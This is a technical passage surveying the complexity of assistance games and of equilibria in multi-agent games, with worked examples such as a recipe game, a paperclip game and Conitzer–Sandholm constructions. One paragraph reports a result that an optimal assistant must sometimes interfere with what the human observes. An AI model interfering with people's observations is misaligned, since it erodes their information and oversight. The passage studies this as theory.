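The same argument fails for a general team because a prescription there needs an entry for every private history. With two possible observations, the number of entries doubles at each step, from 1,024 at step 10 to more than a trillion at step 40, so a computer with polynomial memory cannot store a prescription.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound, and they warn that the reduced problem may still be very challenging. The closest published result is in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which studies an assistant that helps someone with a hidden goal. The paper proves that the short-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world has no randomness of its own, although removing randomness from POMDPs in general lowers the complexity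 to NP. This theorem does not carry over directly to assistance games because it assumes that the person follows a fixed policy given in the problem's description. In an assistance game, the human chooses her policy together with the robot's and could use it to reveal her goal.

A small change to their proof fills the gap (a derivation). The proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a statement of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …, all of these clauses hold" is true. The variables are binary, and a clause holds if at least one of the values it lists occurs. The changed proof uses an assistance game in which the human's type is one clause, and every clause is equally likely. Chance sets the "for every" variables and the robot sets the "there is" variables, one per step, while the state shows only the latest variable and its value. At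 each step the human either waits or stops the game. When she stops, both players receive 1 if the latest value satisfies her clause and 0 otherwise.

If the statement is true, the robot can choose its variables so that every clause is satisfied whatever chance does. The human stops as soon as her clause is satisfied, and the pair always earns 1. If the statement is false, then whatever rule the robot follows, chance can produce values that leave some clause unsatisfied. The human might hold that clause, and then the pair earns 0. She can't warn the robot, because it only sees her wait until the game ends. So the pair can average exactly 1 only if the statement is true. For n variables the game has 2n + 2 states and lasts n + 1 steps, so the translation is fast. Together with the memory argument, this makes the short-horizon assistance game with one human PSPACE-complete.

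This game is as contrived as those in the original proof, which Fern and colleagues call "quite pathological" because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. Most of the difficulty comes from how little the human can express. If she had a free first move with a different action for each type, she could reveal θ, and the rest of the game would be an MDP with a known reward (a derivation).

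Fern and colleagues also look for assumptions under which helping is easy. In one model, the person can do the task competently alone, accepts help whenever it is useful and is never harmed by a bad suggestion. An assistant that offers the most promising help at each step then loses little compared with one that knows the goal. If each useful piece of help earns a bonus of 1, the expected number of missed bonuses is at most the entropy, in bits, of the distribution over goals. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant misses at most ten bonuses on average, however long the task lasts.

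### Reading the human's choices off the robot's values

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid enumerating the prescriptions. Their method searches over plans for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a rule v that selects the next plan according to what the human does. For each plan, the planner stores a value vector α_σ, which lists the expected reward from following the plan for every combination of world state and type. A standard POMDP solver would compute a separate vector for every pairing of a robot plan with a prescription for the human. Malik and colleagues compute only one per robot plan:

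α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

The sum is the value of action aᴴ to a human of type θ, given how the robot will respond. The planner can compute it because the human knows her own type and the planner knows the robot's plan. Once the robot's plan is fixed, one type's action doesn't affect any other type's reward, so the planner can choose the best action for each type separately. For ten types and three actions, it compares 30 numbers instead of trying 59,049 prescriptions. Malik and colleagues prove that this update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for one step of the calculation by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

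The saving relies on the shared payoff. Because the human and the robot receive the same reward, the vector α_σ lists her expected payoffs as well as the robot's. The planner can therefore use it to predict her choice.

The modified update doesn't remove the worst case, because the number of robot plans still grows very quickly with the number of steps. With three human actions and two robot actions, there are 2 plans for one step, 16 for two, 8,192 for three and about a trillion for four (derived by counting), before the solver discards plans that are never best. The number of human actions appears in the exponent of this count, and Malik and colleagues found in tests that extra actions slowed their exact solver much more than extra types did.

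The update was tested on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes. At each step, she and the robot can each prepare one ingredient or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they complete that recipe. The table shows how long exact solvers took with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
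| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The largest measurable speed-up was about 3,500-fold. With a third ingredient, the standard solver did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

### What the joint plan asks of the human

The update also works when the human makes mistakes. The planner can assume that she picks better actions more often, rather than always picking the best one. For example, she might choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β · value), where a larger β describes a more reliable person. The planner still needs to know how her choices depend on those values.

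In the solutions that Malik and colleagues computed, the human acts in ways that teach the robot which recipe she wants. In one version of the game, the robot starts by preparing meat, which both the sandwich and the soup need. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because bread would also fit the soup and might mislead the robot. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer the recipe.

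This plan depends on the human doing her part. In simulations with four recipes, the pair prepared the right one 94 percent of the time when the human followed the optimal teaching policy, and 91 percent when she followed it with random errors. Their success rate fell to 70 percent when she chose ingredients as if cooking alone, and to 41 percent when she also made errors. These figures are averages over four robots trained on different models of the human, and the choice of robot mattered less than the human's behaviour.

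Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people. Participants did clearly better with the robot that expected teaching, but only when there were five possible recipes. The study is weak evidence of how people act spontaneously, because the experimenters told participants which robot expected them to teach.

### How far solvers have come

The largest game in this family that I know to have been tackled is far larger than those in the 2018 experiments. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for building tasks in the video game Minecraft, where the human may have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many types for any computer to write down even one prescription. The method combines a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the human's actions and the rewards. In a study with human players,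 the assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. The method isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so its usefulness at this scale doesn't contradict the worst-case results.

A more recent approach looks for games that are easy to solve exactly. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe planning while the robot is operating as intractable for general assistance games. But they identify a class of games in which the human can reveal her goal in one move without giving up any reward. In their block-building example, the human places one block and then the robot places the last one. For shape A, both blocks go at the side, while for shape B, one goes at the side and one on top, in either order.

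A robot that assumes the human acts as if she were alone can build the wrong shape whatever she does. Suppose she wants A, the robot starts with belief b that she does, and she places her block at the side. Someone who wants A would always do this, and someone who wants B would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, it rises only to one third, so the robot places its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and still completes B. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get A.

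Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that infers that someone who wants B has a reason to start on top, because that is the clearer signal and she loses nothing by using it. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants A, and responds correctly whatever its initial belief. They call a game action-separable if every goal has its own signals and the person loses nothing by using them. For such games, they prove that a single round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies. Their algorithm takes time proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|, given the values that the pair could achieve if the robot knew the goal.

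Action-separable games are a narrow class because every goal needs at least one action that no other goal uses. This implies that a human with three actions can separate at most three goals in one move, and would need several moves to separate ten. Lazarski and Fisac leave the case where goals share a signal to future work, and they test only the block-building task with two goals.

### Where the easy case ends

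All of these methods assume that the human and the robot observe the same state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, where each side may see things that the other does not. They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human acts optimally. This cannot happen in the original game, where neither side can hide the state from the other.

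The complexity also changes when the human and the robot each receive private signals about the world. Even if the human has only one possible type, so that the robot knows exactly what she wants, the problem is a two-player Dec-POMDP with no further restrictions. Planning for it is therefore NEXP-complete by the theorem of Bernstein and colleagues (a derivation). Learning what the human wants doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from coordinating on private evidence.

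Private signals raise the complexity less when only one side has them. If the human sees the full state and everything the robot sees, the problem stays in PSPACE even if much more than θ is hidden from the robot. Given the common information, the human's best action depends only on the current state, so a prescription needs only one entry per state and the memory argument still holds (a derivation). A human who can watch the robot's camera feed and knows the room better than the robot does is in this position. The user of an office assistant usually is not, because the assistant reads messages the user has not opened and the user hears conversations the assistant does not.

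## What changes when the people being helped want different things?

An office assistant also tends to have more than one user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly mention a robot that maximises the collective reward of several humans whose objectives may compete. They compare this case to mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules for people who each pursue their own interest. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), each human maximises her own reward while the robot maximises the sum, so the players no longer share a payoff.

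### Several people with one goal

With several humans, the problem can still be reduced to a POMDP if everyone has the same payoff. Suppose that n humans each have a private type θᵢ, and that they and the robot all receive the welfare Σᵢ Rᵢ(s, a; θᵢ). The humans' tastes may differ a great deal, but each cares about the others' tastes as much as her own. The types are still the only private information, so the coordinator can give each human a rule from types to actions and give the robot an action, as with one human. The POMDP has |S| · |Θ₁| · … · |Θₙ| hidden states (a derivation).

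That product grows quickly, since ten humans with ten types each have ten billion combinations of types for every world state. If the types are independent, though, the planner doesn't have to list the combinations. A human's action rules out some of her own types and gives no evidence about anyone else's, so ten separate lists of ten probabilities are enough to describe the coordinator's belief (a derivation).

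### Two people who share a supply cupboard

Conflict appears once each human cares only about her own payoff. This example adapts the paperclip game, and all its numbers are derived here. Human i values p clips and q staples at θᵢp + (1 − θᵢ)q. Human 1 first makes two items for herself, in any mix of clips and staples. The robot then makes 90 clips, 50 clips and 50 staples, or 90 staples for a cupboard that both humans use. Its goal is to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Everyone knows that θ₂ is 0.3, but only human 1 knows θ₁, which is 0.65 or 1 with equal probability.

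| The robot makes | Human 1 if θ₁ = 0.65 | Human 1 if θ₁ = 1 | Human 2 | Welfare if θ₁ = 0.65 | Welfare if θ₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 clips | 58.5 | 90 | 27 | 85.5 | 117 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 31.5 | 0 | 63 | 94.5 | 63 |

A robot that knew θ₁ would make 50 clips and 50 staples for type 0.65 and 90 clips for type 1, for an average welfare of (100 + 117)/2 = 108.5. A robot that isn't told θ₁ can achieve this only if the two types make different items. The obvious plan is for type 0.65 to make one clip and one staple and for type 1 to make two clips.

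Type 0.65 will not follow this plan. If she makes one of each, she gets 1 from her own items and 50 from the robot's, for a total of 51. If she makes two clips, the robot infers that she is type 1 and makes 90 clips, and she gets 1.3 + 58.5 = 59.8. Whichever items the two types use as signals, type 0.65 gets at most 51.3 by revealing herself and at least 59.2 by copying type 1, so no equilibrium separates the types.

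When both types make two clips, the robot learns nothing and uses the average θ₁ of 0.825. Making 90 clips then gives an expected welfare of 101.25, compared with 100 for the even mix, so the robot makes 90 clips. The average loss of 7.25 comes entirely from the cases where θ₁ is 0.65, in which human 1 gains 8.5 from the robot's output and human 2 loses 23.

Randomising does not recover any of this loss. The robot prefers 90 clips whenever its belief that θ₁ is 1 exceeds 29/63, or about 0.46. Its beliefs after human 1's possible actions must average one half, so at least one action is certain to lead to 90 clips. Type 0.65 would switch to that action from any action certain to lead to the even mix. Every action that occurs in equilibrium therefore leaves the robot's belief at 0.46 or above, where 90 clips is optimal for it. The robot's output is worth 101.25 on average in every equilibrium.

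With a common payoff, the honest plan is stable. If human 1 cared about the total, type 0.65 would value making one of each at 1 + 100 = 101 and making two clips at 1.3 + 85.5 = 86.8, while type 1 would value them at 101 and 119. Human 1 would also have no reason to hide her type if she were the robot's only user, because the robot would make 90 clips for either type. She gains by posing as type 1 only because the robot also serves someone who likes staples.

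### How far honest work can help

Human 1 loses little by posing because her own two items are worth little compared with the robot's 90 or 100. Fickinger and colleagues suggest making use of this link between the value of a human's own work and her incentive to pose. In their model, the robot watches each human work and then acts on the sum of the rewards it infers. Each human gives the reward from her own work β times the weight of the reward from what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, and β is greater than M, each human does best by working as she would without the robot, whatever the others do.

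Smaller values of β help too. Fickinger and colleagues show that in a plurality vote among three people over three options, a voter can gain by acting insincerely for one third of possible preferences when β is 0 and one ninth when β is 1. They also show that a human can compute her best misleading demonstration in polynomial time against a common type of robot, which infers rewards by matching the average features of the behaviour it has seen. Computational difficulty therefore does not protect such a robot against manipulation.

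The clip game shows a limit of this remedy, since honest work may not reveal a person's type. Both types of human 1 prefer clips, so both would make two clips if there were no robot. However much her own work mattered to her, the robot could not learn her type if she behaved as if she were alone.

Human 1 can still prove her type to the robot by giving up value if she makes enough items. Suppose she makes 40, in any mix of clips and staples. There is an equilibrium in which type 0.65 makes 40 clips, while type 1 makes 11 clips and 29 staples that she has no use for. Type 0.65 gets 76 by revealing her type and 75.8 by copying type 1. Type 1 gets 101, compared with 90 if she makes only clips and the robot takes her for type 0.65. The robot chooses correctly every time, and the welfare from its output rises by 7.25 on average. But type 1 gives up 29 units of value, or 14.5 on average across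 types, so the two humans together are worse off than if the robot had learned nothing (a derivation). Michael Spence's model of workers who use education to prove their ability to employers relies on the same mechanism.

### Where the coordinator method breaks

In a team, nobody has to enforce the coordinator's prescriptions, because the best joint plan is also an equilibrium. When players want different things, some may gain by deviating from that plan. In the clip game, for example, it tells a player of type 0.65 to make one of each, and she gains 8.8 by disobeying. A planner must then look for prescriptions that each player would choose to follow, and these may produce less welfare than the best joint plan.

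The robot's belief also becomes harder to determine. If it sees two clips and expects the honest plan, it concludes that θ₁ is 1. If it sees the same two clips but expects both types to make clips, it keeps its belief at one half. Beliefs also depend on prescriptions in a team, but there the robot knows which prescription the human is using, and she has no reason to depart from it. In the clip game, her best action depends on what the robot will believe, which in turn should depend on how she acts.

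Finally, the planner needs a separate value vector for each human to predict her choices, and must score the robot's plan by the sum of those vectors. With only one human, Malik and colleagues could use a single vector for both. Suppose the robot plans to make 90 clips if the human makes two clips, and 50 of each item if she makes one of each. A planner that used total welfare to predict the choice of a human of type 0.65 would expect her to make one of each, since that gives a total of 101 and two clips give 86.8. She actually makes two clips, because her own value is 59.8 for two clips and 51 for one of each.

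Storing separate vectors takes only a little more space, but ties between the robot's plans become a serious problem. At a belief of 29/63, the robot is indifferent between 90 clips and the even mix. A team planner can break such a tie either way, since everyone is indifferent. Here the choice changes human 1's payoff by 8.5 if she is type 0.65 and by 40 if she is type 1. Her value jumps as the robot's belief crosses that point, whereas a team's best value changes continuously with the belief (a derivation).

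### Games in which beliefs do not depend on strategies

The common-information method carries over to some games with conflicting payoffs. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) replaces the single coordinator with one virtual player for each real player. Each virtual player sees only the common information and chooses a prescription for its real player. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the virtual players' game, and vice versa. Because the virtual players all have the same information, it may be possible to solve their game backwards from the last step.

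To make this work, Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues assume that beliefs are strategy-independent. Take any common history and any two sets of strategies that could both have produced it. The probabilities of the hidden state and of everyone's private information, given that history, must be the same under both. The players can then compute the belief without knowing how anyone has been choosing her actions. The algorithm runs as follows:

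1. For each possible belief at the last step, treat the step as a small game in which chance draws the private information from that belief and each player then picks an action. Find an equilibrium and record each player's expected payoff.
2. Move back one step and do the same, adding to each player's immediate payoff the recorded value of the next belief.
3. Continue to the first step. The equilibria of the small games fit together into an equilibrium of the whole game.

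Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues prove that this procedure always succeeds if players may randomise, because every small game then has an equilibrium. The number of small games grows at most exponentially with the horizon, while the number of strategies a brute-force search must check grows doubly exponentially.

A two-step game illustrates the algorithm. Player 1 sees a binary state exactly, player 2 sees it incorrectly with probability one third, and each step's observations and actions become common knowledge one step later. The belief at step 2 depends only on the previous state and actions, which both players know by then. The algorithm finds an equilibrium in which, at step 1, both players choose the opposite of what they see and, at step 2, they always choose 1.

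The assumption holds when players share all their information after one step, but it can fail with longer delays. It also holds, whatever the delay, when nobody's actions affect the state or what the players observe, as when two small traders watch a market that neither can affect.

A lasting private preference violates the assumption. In the clip game, the honest plan and the plan in which both types copy each other can both produce two clips, but the honest plan leads to a belief of 1 and the copying plan to a belief of ½. If chance instead drew a new taste for human 1 at every step, her earlier choices would give no evidence about her current taste, and the belief would not depend on her strategy (a derivation). The method could therefore cover an assistant whose users have brief private moods, but generally not one whose users have lasting private tastes.

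*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) classifies games by whose future payoffs depend on a player's private information. If no one's do, her actions signal nothing that matters. If only her own do, signalling arises because others can use the information to predict what she will do. If both hers and others' do, she may or may not reveal the information, depending on whether revealing it benefits her. The clip game is of this last kind, since θ₁ determines both the value of human 1's own items and which output the robot should choose.

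### Making the beliefs part of the solution

When beliefs depend on strategies, game theorists usually look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies both. Each player's strategy must be optimal at every point in the game given her beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Ouyang and colleagues look for such equilibria in which each player's action depends only on her current private information, the public state and beliefs that anyone could compute from the common history. The equilibrium also includes a rule for updating these common beliefs after each possible action.

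To find such an equilibrium in the clip game, we propose a behaviour for human 1, work out the beliefs it implies, and check whether she would stick to it (a derivation). Each belief in the table is the robot's probability that θ₁ is 1.

| Proposed behaviour | Belief after two clips | Belief after one of each | Does she stick to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0.65 makes one of each, type 1 makes two clips | 1 | 0 | No, type 0.65 gains 8.8 by making two clips |
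| Both make two clips | ½ | 0 (not fixed by Bayes' rule) | Yes |
| Both make one of each | 0 (not fixed by Bayes' rule) | ½ | Yes, a switch costs her 8.2 or 39 |

The equilibrium in the last row depends on a strange belief. If the robot unexpectedly sees two clips, it concludes that human 1 is the type who likes clips less. The definition permits this because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an action that neither type takes in equilibrium. Ouyang and colleagues require only that the new belief exclude states that could not have occurred under any strategy. By default, they suggest updating as if the action carried no information about the player's private state. The robot would then keep its belief at one half and still make 90 clips. Both types would switch to two clips, so the last row would no longer be an equilibrium.

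Ouyang and colleagues also address an objection from Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues to solving such games by belief alone. If one player secretly departs from the expected strategy, the common belief becomes wrong, and she may need to track both the wrong belief and the correct one. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that players' private states evolve independently given the public actions. The common belief can then be wrong only about her own private state, which she knows, so she needs only the belief that the others hold about her. They prove that if everyone else bases their actions only on the common beliefs and their own private state, she loses nothing by doing the same.

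The backward procedure resembles the one for strategy-independent beliefs, but each step is harder because, for every possible belief, one must find behaviour and an update rule together. The behaviour must be an equilibrium given the rule, and the rule must follow from the behaviour. Such a pair is called a fixed point. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that finding one is as complex as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-step game.

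Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, developed a similar method for players who know their own types and see everyone's actions. Their algorithm works backwards to find the equilibrium behaviour for every possible belief, then forwards from the actual starting belief to determine which behaviour and beliefs occur. For games without a fixed end, they replace the backward pass with a single equation that does not change over time. They borrow the idea of a common belief from work on teams, but stress that the team methods cannot themselves compute equilibria.

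"Every possible belief" is a demanding requirement. Only finitely many beliefs could arise in the one-human assistance game, but in a general-sum game players may have to randomise, and an action can then shift the probability of a type by any amount without ruling it out. The possible beliefs form a continuum (a derivation), so a computer has to approximate them unless the equations have a simple form.

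### No general guarantee of a solution

Every finite game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it is less clear that there is always one in which players use the history only for what it implies about the common beliefs. The usual existence proofs require payoffs to change continuously with strategies, and in these games they may not. Ouyang and colleagues show this with two agents who share a radio channel. Each can store one packet of data and sees only her own store, and both earn 1 when exactly one of them transmits. An agent whose store is full loses a packet with probability one half, which reduces her payoff by 2.

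Suppose that in the last round agent 1 has a packet and believes there is a one-half probability that agent 2 has one too. If agent 2 thinks the probability that agent 1 has a packet is slightly below two thirds, both transmit whenever they can, and agent 1's expected payoff is 0. If agent 2 thinks it is slightly above two thirds, agent 2 stays silent and agent 1 gets 1. So a tiny change in agent 2's belief can change agent 1's expected payoff by a full unit.

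Ouyang and colleagues conjecture that an equilibrium exists in general, but they prove it only for games in which no action affects the state and no player's payoff depends on her own private information. Players in such games can do without signalling, which makes an equilibrium easy to construct. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) proves existence for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For other games it gives only sufficient conditions, partly because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, so a belief may not have a single value.

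*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) claims to prove that the equations of Vasal and colleagues always have a solution. Its argument first establishes an equilibrium for the whole game and then infers a solution at each step, although payoffs at individual steps can be discontinuous. However, *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021), by Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, finds that equilibria that compress the common information need not exist in games between teams whose members share observations after a delay. A counterexample with one member per team would be hard to reconcile with the 2020 proof. For players with lasting private preferences, it is safer to treat the existence of such equilibria as unsettled.

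Tang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if players compress only their private information and may condition on the whole common history. This does little to reduce the computation in an assistance game, because each human's private information is already just her type. If two humans and a robot have three actions each, there are about 206 trillion possible common histories after ten steps (derived by counting).

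Even when a computer can find a belief-based equilibrium, better equilibria may exist. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) studies games with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, again with strategy-independent beliefs. Under some further conditions, these games have exactly one common-information equilibrium, which can be found by solving a sequence of linear equations. The paper also gives an example with other Nash equilibria that this method cannot find.

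Ouyang and colleagues point to the repeated prisoner's dilemma as another case in which players can use history that has no direct effect on payoffs. Suppose the game has no fixed end, a discount factor of at least one half, and the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for a lone defector). The players can then sustain cooperation by agreeing to defect forever after anyone defects. But players who respond only to the belief cannot punish a defection, because nothing is hidden in this game and the belief never changes. They defect in every round, for a welfare of 2 per round instead of 6 (a derivation).

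## How hard is it to find an equilibrium when nothing is hidden?

The clip game is difficult both because human 1 has a private type and because she wants something different from the robot. To isolate the effect of conflict, suppose that all players know the state, everyone's payoffs and every past action. If they shared one payoff, they would face an MDP, which a planner can solve in polynomial time. Any further difficulty comes from the differences between their payoffs.

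### Finding some equilibrium of a one-shot game

The simplest case has one state and one step. Two players each pick one of n actions at the same time, and a table lists their payoffs. Given the actions each player uses with positive probability in an equilibrium, linear programming can find the probabilities. But there are (2ⁿ − 1)² possible pairs of these sets of actions, or about 1.1 trillion when n is 20. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path from one candidate to the next instead of trying them all, but the path can be exponentially long.

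Papadimitriou defined PPAD largely to capture the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, and conjectured that the problem is PPAD-complete, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts. More than a decade later, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the conjecture for four-player games. Two pairs of researchers then independently reduced the number to three, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), by Chen, Deng and Teng. Chen and Deng then proved it for two players. Two-player games had seemed easier, partly because they always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three or more players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, so the theorems for those games concern approximate equilibria.

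The proofs encode a path-following puzzle as a game. They first turn the puzzle into a continuous function f from a cube to itself, built so that f(x) is close to x only when x is near the end of a path. They then build a game around f. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) describes a version with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice's probabilities encode a point x, and Bob's encode a point y. Alice earns more the closer x is to y, while Bob earns more the closer y is to f(x). Both are satisfied only if x = y = f(x), so an equilibrium gives the end of a path. The hard part is writing Bob's incentives into a payoff table, because each entry depends on only one of Alice's actions, while f(x) depends on all her probabilities.

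PPAD-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium would yield one for every problem in PPAD, including approximating fixed points of continuous functions. Nobody has found such an algorithm, though PPAD-completeness doesn't prove that none exists. The problem can't be NP-complete, because an equilibrium always exists, but *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls it "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be" given that restriction. The paper also argues that if Nash's existence theorem is relevant to debates about free markets, so is the difficulty of finding equilibria.

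*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports a proof by Chen, Deng and Teng that, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of PPAD, no algorithm is fast even after random perturbations of the payoffs, so the hard games are not isolated cases. Many games are still easy, though. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium, so complete conflict is easier to handle than partial conflict.

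### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Computing Nash Equilibria* explains that finding an ε-equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when ε is 1/n^δ, where n is the number of actions and δ is any fixed number above 0. With δ = ½, ε is 0.1 for 100 actions and 0.01 for 10,000.

The problem becomes easier if ε stays fixed as the game grows, and Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a simple algorithm for this case. Suppose we draw about (log n)/ε² actions at random from each player's mix in any equilibrium. With positive probability, we get samples that form an ε-equilibrium when each player picks uniformly at random from her own sample. An algorithm can therefore find an ε-equilibrium by trying every pair of samples of that size, which takes quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n/ε²). Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ for a thousand actions and 10¹²⁰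 for a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand (a derivation).

Because of this algorithm, the problem with fixed ε is unlikely to be PPAD-complete, since every problem in PPAD would then have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. A lower bound therefore needs a stronger assumption. Rubinstein uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which states that solving the path-following puzzle takes roughly 2ᵐ time when the programs describing its network have length m. He proves that, under this hypothesis, there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n). Since o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, this bound nearly matches the algorithm. His proof translates a puzzle of length m into a game with about 2^√m actions per player, so an algorithm much faster than quasi-polynomial would solve the puzzle in much less than 2ᵐ steps.

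An earlier paper by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), had derived a similar bound from a conjecture known as "PCP for PPAD", which Rubinstein's theorem doesn't depend on. The conjecture is about circuits, which are networks of variables connected by gates that constrain their values. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard, and the conjecture is that finding values that satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of the gates is also PPAD-hard.

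But his theorem does not specify ε, so it leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could always find an equilibrium to within, say, one percent of the payoff range.

### An equilibrium that is easy to find and bad for everyone

Some games have an equilibrium that takes no work to find but is the wrong one. In the following game, two people answer a question, and a rule requires the answer to be yes. Each can say yes, say no, object that the other has broken the rule, or leave. The game is symmetric, and the table gives the payoff of the person choosing the row.

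| | Other says yes | Other says no | Other objects | Other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Say no | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Object | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Leave | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players leaving is an equilibrium, because each gets 0 and a player who did anything else would get −2. Both saying yes is also an equilibrium, because each gets 1 and neither can do better by switching. Both saying no is not, because either player could earn 2 by objecting. There are no other equilibria. If we add a second rule, that the answer must be no, with its own objection that earns 2 against a player who says yes, then both saying yes is no longer an equilibrium and only both leaving remains (a derivation).

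The game is a simplified case of a construction in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002). The full construction starts from a logical formula with n yes/no variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several answers. A player can give an answer to one variable, challenge a variable, object to a clause or leave. Challenging a variable raises a player's payoff if the other player answers it too rarely, and objecting to a clause does so if the other's answers break it. In a good equilibrium, therefore, both players choose with equal probability among n answers that together satisfy the formula, and each earns 1. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the only other equilibrium is for both to leave, which gives each a payoff of 0.

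A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a game with 701 actions per player. Anyone can name the bad equilibrium without reading the formula, but the good one exists only if the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard to decide. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium whose welfare reaches a given level, even if that level is the highest welfare that any outcome of the game could give. The best equilibrium has a welfare of 2 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't, so an algorithm that always found an equilibrium with even one percent of the best equilibrium's welfare would also decide whether the formula has a solution (a derivation).

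Gilboa and Zemel had earlier shown that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and proved weaker versions of some other results. Conitzer and Sandholm's construction also proves that it is NP-hard to tell whether player 1 can get at least a given payoff in some equilibrium, or whether she ever uses a particular action in an equilibrium.

### Letting a shared signal coordinate the players

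In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. The probability that they play the pair (a, b) is therefore a product x(a)y(b), and conditions that contain such products are not linear. A correlated equilibrium needs only one probability p(a, b) for each pair. The condition that player 1 doesn't gain by playing a′ when told to play a is

Σ over b of p(a, b) · [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0

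where u₁ is her payoff, and the condition for player 2 is similar. With 100 actions each, this makes 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 linear conditions. Welfare is also linear in p, so the same program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare (a derivation).

Conitzer and Sandholm's game shows how much difference this makes. With three variables and eight clauses, each ruling out a different one of the eight possible sets of answers, no solution exists, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players, who have 18 actions each, to leave. Suppose instead that a trusted device flips a coin for each variable to fix its answer. The device then independently picks a random variable for each player and privately tells her to give that variable's answer.

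If both players follow the device, they never contradict each other, so each earns 1. Objecting to a clause earns −1 if the other player's answer satisfies it and 2 if not. Whatever a player has been told, the other's answer satisfies any given clause with probability at least one third, so objecting earns at most ⅓ · (−1) + ⅔ · 2 = 1 on average. No other deviation earns more than 1. The device therefore produces a correlated equilibrium with a welfare of 2, while the only Nash equilibrium has a welfare of 0. The device works for any formula in which each clause mentions three different variables, so the question that is NP-hard for Nash equilibria is trivial for correlated equilibria of these games (a derivation).

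### When play continues over many steps

The table shows how the results change when a fully observed game lasts for many steps. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, so a player behaves the same way each time the game returns to that state.

| Game | Some Nash equilibrium | Some coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | PPAD-complete | polynomial time |
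| Finite horizon, all move at once | PPAD-complete | polynomial time |
| Finite horizon, players take turns | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Infinite horizon, stationary policies | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
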